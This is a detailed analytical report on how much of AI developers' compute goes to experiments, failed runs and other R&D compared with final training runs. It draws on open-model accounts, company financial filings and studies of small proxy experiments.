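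### Earlier OLMo models

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers several generations of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their 813 development runs used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so development added 50% to the electricity needed for final training.

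About two thirds of the development GPU-hours went to models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the same sizes as the main models, but these runs were short. The 375 runs with 7 billion parameters averaged about 720 GPU-hours each, enough to train on about 20 billion tokens at the speed Ai2 later reached with Olmo 3. The final models of that size trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens.

The 50% figure is probably too low by the definitions used for the other projects. Of the 913 megawatt-hours, 84 went to models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those models as development raises the overhead to 66%.

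Development's share also depends on the unit. Development used 50% as much energy as the final runs but 44% as much water, because Ai2 trained its largest model in Iowa, where generating electricity consumes more water. In GPU-hours, the figure appears to be about 70%. The paper gives a total of 1.65 million GPU-hours, which leaves 970,000 for the final runs after subtracting development. Dividing the final runs' energy by those hours gives 940 watts per chip, but an H100 can draw only about 840, even with 20% added for cooling and other overheads. The total must therefore omit some final runs, probably ones on other hardware, so the true figure is lower than 70%.

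The 2026 paper misstates this earlier result. It says that development made up about 50% of total compute in the older project and 82% for Olmo 3, but the 50% was relative to the final runs, so development was only a third of the total. Measured in energy, development rose from 33% of the total to 81%, a considerably larger increase than the paper claims. Relative to the final runs, it rose from 50% to over 400%.

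### Logs that nobody has totalled

Marin, the community behind the Delphi ladder, publishes more about its experiments than almost any other developer. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares code, data, settings and training logs. Marin also records all its experiments as public issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But these records cover separate runs, so calculating a development overhead would require finding the compute for each run and adding it up.

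Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model reports 6.4 trillion training tokens, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but counts only the tokens that contributed to the final model. After the first 2.7 trillion, Marin tried restarting the run and switching to a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It discarded both attempts, changed the architecture and trained on another 2.7 trillion tokens. It then ran a final stage, found anomalies in the result and ran a replacement on 1.1 trillion tokens. If the rejected final stage was as long as its replacement, it alone would add 17% to the reported compute.

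Marin's separate test runs can be large too. One mixture-of-experts run used about 8% as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter model. Marin forecast the run's loss in advance, and Liang (2026) announced the result in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*.

*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose a data mix, is a smaller project that reported all its compute. The whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours, of which the reported experiments took about 34,000. The other third went to preliminary work and failed jobs. The study has no flagship, but it shows how a few large runs can use much of a project's compute. Ten runs with 4 billion parameters took 17,000 GPU-hours, while more than 7,000 models with 100 million parameters or fewer took 6,600.

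### Older cases

The highest ratio of development compute to final training compute comes from a small model. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, analysed the logs for LISA, a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours. Over about six months, its developers ran 4,789 jobs, which took 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much. The jobs included 123 searches for good settings, and the shortest job crashed after three minutes. When a full-size run takes one chip five days, researchers can test nearly every idea at full size and have little reason to test on a series of smaller models first.

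In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that largely copied the settings of OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) estimates the carbon emissions from developing the model at 75 tonnes, and adds in a footnote that the total is "roughly 2× higher" with ablations, baselines and downtime. This probably means twice as high, which is an overhead of about 100%.

Much of that may be downtime. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months. At the top speed Meta reports for its 992 chips, training on 300 billion tokens would have taken only about 25 days.

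BLOOM, another 2022 model of about the same size, came from a large research collaboration that Hugging Face started. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the final run caused about 37% of the project's emissions from computing. The other 63% came from intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work, an overhead of 170% relative to the final run's emissions.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million is the best-known figure for the cost of training a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes development. The report lists 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final run: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for a stage on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

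DeepSeek's figure was the rental value of the chips for one training run of V3. It did not include the further training needed for R1, the reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Many news reports then presented the figure, often rounded to $6 million, as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI, and compared it with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres, research and serving customers.

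A fair comparison would set DeepSeek-V3's final run against another final run, such as Llama 3's, which took about 11 times as many GPU-hours. V3 was an unusually efficient model, but even this difference is much smaller than the gap between $6 million and several billion dollars.

DeepSeek's development overhead is unknown. The total would be about $9 million if the overhead matched SmolLM3's, and about $31 million if it matched Olmo 3's. Neither is a good estimate, because DeepSeek had already tested much of the architecture in V2, and V3's post-training used the output of an R1-series model whose training is not included in the figure.

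Ai2's headline price for Olmo 3 leaves out most of the compute used for the model family. Ettinger and colleagues criticise reporting a single dollar amount and describe the training schedule instead, but they still give a price of $2.75 million for training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, based on 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the 8.3 million GPU-hours used for the whole family come to $16.7 million, not counting synthetic data.

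### Why the overheads are so much higher than for ladders

| Project | Unit | Final runs | Development | Development overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) | GPU-hours | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 461% |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | GPU-hours | 276,000 | 161,000 | 58%, without post-training |
| Earlier OLMo models (2024–25) | energy | 913 MWh | 459 MWh | 50%, or 66% with unreleased models |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | GPU-hours | 2,788,000 | undisclosed | unknown |
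| BLOOM (2022) | carbon | 37% of total | 63% of total | 170% |
| OPT-175B (2022) | carbon | 75 tonnes | about the same | about 100%, with downtime |
| LISA (2018) | GPU-hours | 120 | 240,000 | about 200,000% |

SmolLM3's overhead is 100 to 200 times that of Llama 3's ladder, almost entirely because Llama 3's final run took 112 times as many GPU-hours as SmolLM3's. Hugging Face used 161,000 GPU-hours for its whole development effort, while Meta used an estimated 85,000 to 150,000 for its ladder. If Meta had repeated every SmolLM3 experiment and restart, it would have added about 0.5% to the compute for Llama 3.

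Olmo 3's reported development compute is much larger relative to its final runs than Llama 3's, partly because Olmo 3's final runs took about a twentieth as many GPU-hours. But Ai2 also used 6.85 million GPU-hours on development, which is some 45 to 80 times as many as Meta used on its ladder and equal to 22% of Llama 3's final run. Ai2's total also includes work on data, architecture, settings and several kinds of post-training, for which Meta has not disclosed its compute.

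### Why frontier companies may differ

Final runs at the leading companies are far larger than any in the table. Many experiments don't have to grow with them, because a test with 1 billion parameters takes the same compute whether the flagship has 3 billion or 400 billion. This suggests that overhead is lower at the leading companies, but only if they don't run larger or more numerous experiments. However, Olmo 3's final runs took five times as many GPU-hours as SmolLM3's, and its overhead was eight times higher. Some of that difference comes from post-training, which SmolLM3's account omits, but Olmo 3's overhead is much higher even without it.

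On the other hand, some projects borrowed recipes and so avoided experiments that others had already run. Marin gave its 8-billion-parameter model the same settings as the Llama 3.1 model of that size, and OPT followed GPT-3. Hugging Face advises anyone training a model to start from a proven design, and notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture. A frontier company can build on its own earlier models, but it has to find most further improvements itself.

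The groups in the table also have different aims. Ai2 and Marin publish their experiments for other researchers to use, so they have reason to run some that a company interested only in the final model would skip. Companies may do long-term research that would not be counted toward any single model.

Energy and carbon are imperfect substitutes for FLOP. Carbon emissions depend on the power supply. By the figures in *LLaMA* (2023), each kilowatt-hour caused about four times the emissions for OPT as for BLOOM. This distorts comparisons of total emissions between projects, but it mostly cancels out when one divides a project's development emissions by those of its final run in the same data centre. Differences in how hard the chips work still distort this ratio. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for others to generate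 answers, and drew 130 to 220 watts instead of about 600. Each of those GPU-hours involved far less computation than a GPU-hour of pre-training, and energy use reflects that difference only roughly.

The overhead also depends on which models count as final products. If Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model were the only one, and all the family's other compute counted as development, the overhead would be 585% instead of 461%. Large companies share experiments across many more models, so outsiders have mostly had to base their estimates on a company's total spending.

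## What company accounts and internal measurements show

A company's accounts sometimes show its total spending on R&D compute. If outsiders can also estimate the cost of its final runs, they can subtract that from the total to estimate spending on experiments without counting them one by one. However, the remainder also includes everything else the company did with its chips.

### OpenAI in 2024

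The best-known estimate of this kind is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for customers) and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years".

The $1 billion is only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute, because amortising a cost means recording it in instalments. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which makes the full amount $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two costs together to get $5 billion of R&D compute. The total would be $6 billion if OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, or $4 billion if it did not spread it at all.

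The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI considers the totals about right, because OpenAI had around $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly made a large loss. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, so its cloud bills reflect almost all the compute it used.

The next step is to estimate the cost of the final runs. By far the most expensive was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the number of chips and the length of the run than about its FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It therefore calculated the cost directly:

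cost = chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

The low and high inputs below come from Epoch AI. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each pair, which suits ranges where the high value is a multiple of the low one.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
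| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The middle estimate is about $400 million, for a run that used six times as many GPU-hours as Llama 3's training run. Epoch AI gives each input a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high value. All three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million.

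Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's other models from their training compute. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $69 million at $2 per GPU-hour and the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3. Its estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, was 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $1.4 million to $139 million. Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series reasoning models took an additional 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on.

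Final runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. That is about a sixth of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training compute, so "training" in a company's accounts can include far more than the runs that produced its released models.

The estimated share of R&D spending that went to final training runs varies only between 8% and 12% under different assumptions about amortisation. Uncertainty about GPT-4.5 matters more and gives a range of about 6% to 17%. Even if every model's compute and price were at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, final runs would cost about $1.7 billion at Llama 3's training speed, or a third of the total. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of R&D spending.

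The exact share of spending that went to final runs is much less meaningful, because GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four fifths of it. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 but not released it, the final-run share would have been about 2% instead of 10%, with the same experiments and total spending.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026, two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu used these accounts to repeat the calculation. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes their final training runs easier to estimate.

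| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final-run share | Other R&D ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |

For comparison, the development overhead for Olmo 3 was 4.6 times its final runs, between the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai.

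Companies pay for a model's training some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

The choice of lag matters when spending grows quickly. In a separate breakdown of the accounts, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $33 million for the second half of 2024. Spending therefore rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, and moving the window by one quarter would greatly change Z.ai's total.

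Denain and Wu converted FLOP to dollars by simulation. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew a utilisation and a price per GPU-hour at random from plausible ranges and applied both to every model. Where a company had not disclosed enough to determine a model's FLOP, they drew that at random too. Using one utilisation for all models keeps the uncertainty wide, because errors in it do not average out across models. But if MiniMax and Z.ai achieved similar utilisation, such an error would move both companies' shares in the same direction, and the gap between the shares would be more reliable than either share.

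They describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, almost a factor of two in each direction. A similar margin around Z.ai's share would run from about 6% to 24%.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, and Denain and Wu give two different ranges for its utilisation: 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 10% and 3%, imply costs per FLOP that differ by a factor of three. Suppose reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of a model's training FLOP and the rest runs at 23% utilisation, the midpoint of their range for pre-training. Reinforcement learning is then 20% of the final run's cost using the main-text range and 45% using the appendix range, which also makes the whole run cost 44% more. The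 choice of range could noticeably change the final-run share of a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, but it matters less for models that use little of it.

### One video model

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. Denain and Wu estimate that the training cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

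Hailuo 02 is estimated to account for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, but its estimated cost of $18 million is 56% of the $32 million implied by a 22.6% final-run share. Either way, it matters more than any other model. If MiniMax's other models cost $17 million, as the 12.2% figure implies, the interval for Hailuo 02 alone would allow a final-run share from 16% to 48%.

Without Hailuo, MiniMax's final-run share is 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low for a fair comparison. Denain and Wu point out that it excludes the cost of Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute equaled its share of revenue, final runs would account for about 18% of R&D compute in the rest of the company.

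Denain and Wu use $141 million as MiniMax's total R&D compute spending for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If it spent as much in that quarter as its average for the first three quarters of 2025, the total would be $189 million and the final run's share would be 17%.

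Z.ai's total is probably too low as well, because it covers fees for rented computing but not the hardware that Z.ai owns or leases. Denain and Wu think rented chips did most of the computing, so the correction is likely to be small, but it would lower Z.ai's share.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If only a tenth of R&D compute goes to final runs, a competitor that already knew what worked could in principle reproduce the results for a tenth of the money. A company at the frontier must test many plausible ideas to find out which work at scale. A follower can read publications, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its outputs (distillation). Just knowing that something is possible sometimes helps. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do.

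MiniMax fits this prediction, since its share was more than twice OpenAI's and Anthropic has accused it of a distillation campaign that extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. Z.ai does not fit, because its share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's, even though it was also behind the frontier and spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did. There is weak evidence that Z.ai learned from Claude too. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu note that the model could have picked this up from AI-generated text on the web.

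They conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. The corrections above weaken the case further, because a MiniMax share of 17% or 18% would roughly halve the gap between the two Chinese companies. MiniMax also makes an unusual range of products for its size, and a company that trains separate text and video models may divide its compute differently for reasons unrelated to imitation.

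The final-run share is also a poor test of the idea. Suppose a leader uses 900 units of compute on experiments and other research and 100 on its final run. A follower that learns from the leader needs only 90 units for research, and only 10 for its final run because the leader's recipe is more efficient than one the follower would have found itself. The follower uses 90% less compute than the leader in total, but its final-run share is also 10%. Imitation raises the share only if it cuts research compute by a larger percentage than final-run compute.

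The total cost of reaching a given level of performance would be a better measure. Z.ai spent $216 million on all its R&D compute for a year, less than half of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on final runs alone in 2024. This is consistent with large savings from following other developers, but a proper comparison would have to match models of equal ability and account for the cheaper chips and better methods available later.

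MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more than the minimum needed to follow other developers. Hugging Face started SmolLM3 from a proven recipe, and the main run took 63% of the compute Hugging Face reported. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took between an eighth and a quarter of the money. Part of the difference arises because Hugging Face left out post-training and earlier models, but both Chinese companies evidently used their chips for much more than checking that a borrowed recipe worked.

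### Anthropic's prospectus

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would provide better data. Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

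Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That means at least $4.5 billion for R&D in six months, almost as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2024. If nearly all the rest of the budget also went to R&D, the figure would be about $6 billion or more.

These figures do not separate final runs from other R&D, so they cannot give a final-run share. The size of the total does not rule out a high share either. For final runs to take half of $4.5 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.2 billion on them in six months, nearly six times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. However, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts annual spending growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At those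 rates, spending rises 9 to 16 times in two years, and spending on final runs could have grown as fast or faster.

The amounts for 2025 come from press reports rather than the prospectus. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models in 2025 as its R&D compute. It derives the $2.7 billion for inference from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The two add up to $6.8 billion. Sacra, a company that researches private firms, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. That leaves $2.4 billion of the total for the last quarter, slightly more than the $2.05 billion in the previous quarter, so the press figures fit the later accounts well.

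Epoch AI's figures also show how R&D compares with inference at each company:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D as part of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

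R&D took the majority in every case, but its share depends on how many customers a company has. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in the half-year, so it needed few chips to serve its customers. OpenAI's figure leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

The other stock market listings have added little information so far. *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, whose AI division also trains large models, went public in June 2026 and that OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. A supplier's filing can show how much compute a customer has bought, but not whether the customer uses it to train a flagship model, run experiments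 or answer users' questions.

Epoch AI still publishes on the industry's finances, but in late November 2026 its index of that work, *The finances of AI*, listed no newer estimate of the share of spending that goes to final training runs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced Epoch's estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity, but these combine research, training and inference. The latest estimates of the final-run share therefore cover spending that ended in September 2025.

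### One week in July

A company's internal measurements could avoid many of these problems, because its systems record what each chip is doing. In September 2026, Anthropic published a first set of such measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

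From July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute and AI-driven R&D for about 12%, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap, since an AI system can do safety research, so at least about 82% of R&D compute went to other work.

Both percentages classify compute by what the work is for or who does it, not by whether a run produced a released model, so neither is a final-run share or a development overhead. For example, a safety experiment on a small model would count towards the 6%, but an experiment testing a new data mix would not. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not measure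 the company's total safety effort.

The 12% is a sign that the makeup of R&D compute is changing. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. R&D compute includes the chips that run AI researchers, even when those researchers are reading code or writing plans rather than training anything. This use was probably negligible in 2024, but at Anthropic in July 2026, AI-driven R&D took a slightly larger share of R&D compute than final runs took of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024.

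A single week would also be a poor basis for estimating the final run's share, because large runs start and stop. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training run is $390 million over 122 days, or $3.2 million a day, while OpenAI's R&D spending averaged $13.7 million a day. Measured in a week during training, the run would have been about 24% of R&D spending. Measured two months after it finished, it would have been zero. Its share over the whole year was about 8%.

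Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, including these measurements, but the data may still not be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers.

### What else the R&D total includes

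In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion more on R&D compute than on its final training runs. This difference should not all be counted as the cost of experiments for GPT-4.5 and the other released models.

If OpenAI's development overhead matched SmolLM3's 58%, experiments, failures and restarts would have cost about $280 million, or 6% of the $4.5 billion. If it matched Olmo 3's 461%, the highest of the recent projects in the previous section, they would have cost $2.2 billion, which would still leave half of the $4.5 billion unexplained. A scaling ladder with the same overhead as Llama 3's would have added only $1 million to $2.5 million to the cost of GPT-4.5.

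OpenAI may simply have run far more experiments than Ai2 did relative to its final runs. But several other uses could also be large:

- **Unreleased models.** One abandoned run the size of GPT-4.5 would account for 9% of the remainder. Models that OpenAI was still working on at the end of the year count as well.
- **Synthetic data.** The data that Ai2 generated for Olmo 3 caused about as much carbon as all the final runs. A similar ratio at OpenAI would mean roughly half a billion dollars.
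- **Basic research.** Some of this never contributes to a product, and some contributes to models several years later.
- **Idle time.** OpenAI's cloud bills cover this too.

Outsiders cannot tell how the $4.5 billion was divided among these. Two companies that use the same share of their compute for final runs could work very differently. One might run thousands of small tests, while the other trains several large models and releases only the best.

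Price differences can also distort comparisons in dollars. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower margins mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. If a company rents expensive chips at short notice to serve customers or rush through experiments, and trains its flagship on cheaper long-term capacity, the final run will take a smaller share of its spending than of its compute. Correcting for this, for utilisation and for the delay between spending and release requires assumptions, because the necessary figures are not in the accounts.

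More detailed disclosures would make it easier to measure how much compute goes to experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Their made-up example of such a disclosure lists idle chips separately, at 7%, while company accounts include them in the total. But it groups all R&D on AI capabilities together, at 64%, without separating out final runs. They want to make it possible to slow AI development by moving compute to other uses, and for that purpose it makes little difference whether a chip is training the flagship or a small test model. A disclosure would have to divide that 64% further to show the share spent on experiments.

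## How small an experiment can be and still inform the large run

The compute a developer spends on experiments depends on how many it runs and how large each one has to be. Accounts of finished models don't show whether smaller experiments would have been enough. Several research groups have tested this by running experiments at one size and checking the results at a larger one. They got useful answers with between 0.01% and 7% of the larger run's compute, depending on the question, although most of their larger models were still tiny by commercial standards.

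### Finding settings on a small model

The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the model. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, and the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. The rate that worked best in the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest one.

The reason is how signals add up. Each unit in a network multiplies the signal from every unit in the previous layer by a parameter called a weight, then adds the results. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and a sum of n terms grows only as √n. The usual starting weights compensate for this growth. But training adjusts the weights in directions related to the signals they multiply, so the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows in proportion to n. In a very wide model, where n is large,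 a single adjustment can make the output extremely large. Lowering the learning rate for the whole model prevents this, but then the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers and doesn't have this problem, would barely learn.

Yang and colleagues instead give each kind of layer its own rule. With Adam, a common optimiser, the learning rate of the middle and output layers is inversely proportional to the model's width, while that of the first layer stays the same. The output layer also starts with smaller weights. Each training step then changes every layer's signals by about the same amount at any width, so a developer can tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one, where they also work well.

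The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, which trained on 300 billion tokens. The small stand-in, or proxy, had the same design but only 40 million parameters. Yang and colleagues tried 350 random combinations of settings on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion each. The search therefore took this fraction of the final run's compute:

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 6.5%

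The paper rounds this to 7%. A short run used 0.008% of the final run's compute, and a long one used 0.03%. About a fifth of the runs diverged, meaning training became unstable and failed, but the total includes their compute.

The tuned model beat the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter version. Better settings may not explain all of this, because the new model also represented token positions differently and used more precise arithmetic. The team had not planned to change the arithmetic, but the first attempts at the large run kept diverging because some numbers were too small for the 16-bit format, so they switched to 32-bit. The 467 small runs in their search had not prepared them for this problem.

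Many small trials can also be more reliable than a few large ones. In a translation test, Yang and colleagues used the same compute to run either 5 trials of the full model or 64 trials of one a quarter as wide, and repeated each search 25 times. The median scores on a standard measure of translation quality were similar, at 35.0 for the full-size searches and 35.3 for the small ones, but the 25th percentiles were 33.6 and 35.3.

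The relative overhead of this method depends mostly on how much compute the target model takes to train, because the proxy can stay the same size as the target grows. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, a search with a 13-million-parameter proxy added about 100% to the compute of training the model once. The GPT-3 search would have added 0.002% to Llama 3's training compute.

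Settings that mainly prevent a model from memorising its data, such as dropout, do not transfer well, and new data may require a new search. The theory covers only width, but Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings generally also transfer to deeper models and longer runs, provided the proxy is at least about 256 units wide and 4 layers deep and trains for at least 5,000 steps.

### Forecasting test scores

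Developers also use small experiments to predict how good the final model will be. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the benchmark scores of Ai2's OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size.

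The ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.3% of the compute for the 13-billion-parameter model, and just under 1% of the compute for both together. The largest run in the ladder used 38% of the ladder's compute. Extrapolating from that run to the full models meant scaling up compute by a factor of about 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 200 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

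The forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight benchmarks. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The forecasts for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions on which Meta predicted Llama 3's performance well, were about 17% too low. Forecasts tended to be worst on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of its training. A developer can therefore identify many of the unreliable benchmarks before training a larger model.

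An average error of 4 points is probably too large for choosing between two good recipes, which may differ by less than that. But small models can often show which recipe will do better even when they can't predict either score.

### Choosing between datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly predict which of two datasets is better for training a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets, with three random starting points, for 1,050 models in total. The largest had about 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in the small models also did so in the largest models.

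Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training one of these models took 1.9% of the compute of a run at the largest size. A developer who made ten separate choices this way should expect to get about two wrong, though most mistakes would probably be between datasets of similar quality.

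The 1.9% is for one dataset. Testing all 25 would take 48% of the compute of the run the tests were meant to inform. That is far less compute than training 25 models at full size, but small tests can still add up to a large overhead when there are many candidates.

The tests can be much smaller if researchers measure the probability a model gives to the right answers, as Meta did in its forecasts, instead of the model's score. With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues predicted the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target's compute. That is roughly enough to train a model with 10 million parameters on a billion tokens. At that size, testing all 25 datasets would take about 0.25% of the target's compute.

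The method doesn't work for every benchmark. On two mathematics benchmarks, small models did little better than chance at predicting which dataset would give the higher score, whichever measure Magnusson and colleagues used. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were predictable only from partly trained models of the target size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried training models of several sizes on each dataset and extrapolating the trend. None of the eight versions of this method they tested led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one model size. If this holds for larger models, a developer doesn't need to train models of several sizes on every data mix it considers. However, a ranking at one size will be wrong when one dataset overtakes another as models grow. The trends in the study crossed often, though it was hard to tell real crossings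 from noise.

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the target runs were small. Each of the largest took 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a third of what Meta used for a single dataset test with a half-trained Llama 3 model. Extrapolating from 150 million parameters to 1 billion covered only about a 50-fold increase in compute, compared with 3,800-fold for Llama 3's ladder.

Small tests can also go wrong because of their settings. Researchers often train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that a developer will tune the final run to suit whichever dataset it picks, so a test with fixed settings may favour the dataset that suits those settings best. Tuning every small model separately would multiply the compute, but the paper found that lowering the learning rate for all of them, which needs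 no extra runs, made the results closely match those of large, fully tuned models across 23 datasets.

The compute saved by running small experiments varies by field. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), which covers models that rank items in recommendation feeds, reports that its method cut the compute used for experiments by 79% to 88%. For the larger of its two models, some raw results from the small proxy were off by about twice the normal noise, but correcting them with a fitted curve brought the errors below the noise.

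### Results that other developers can reuse

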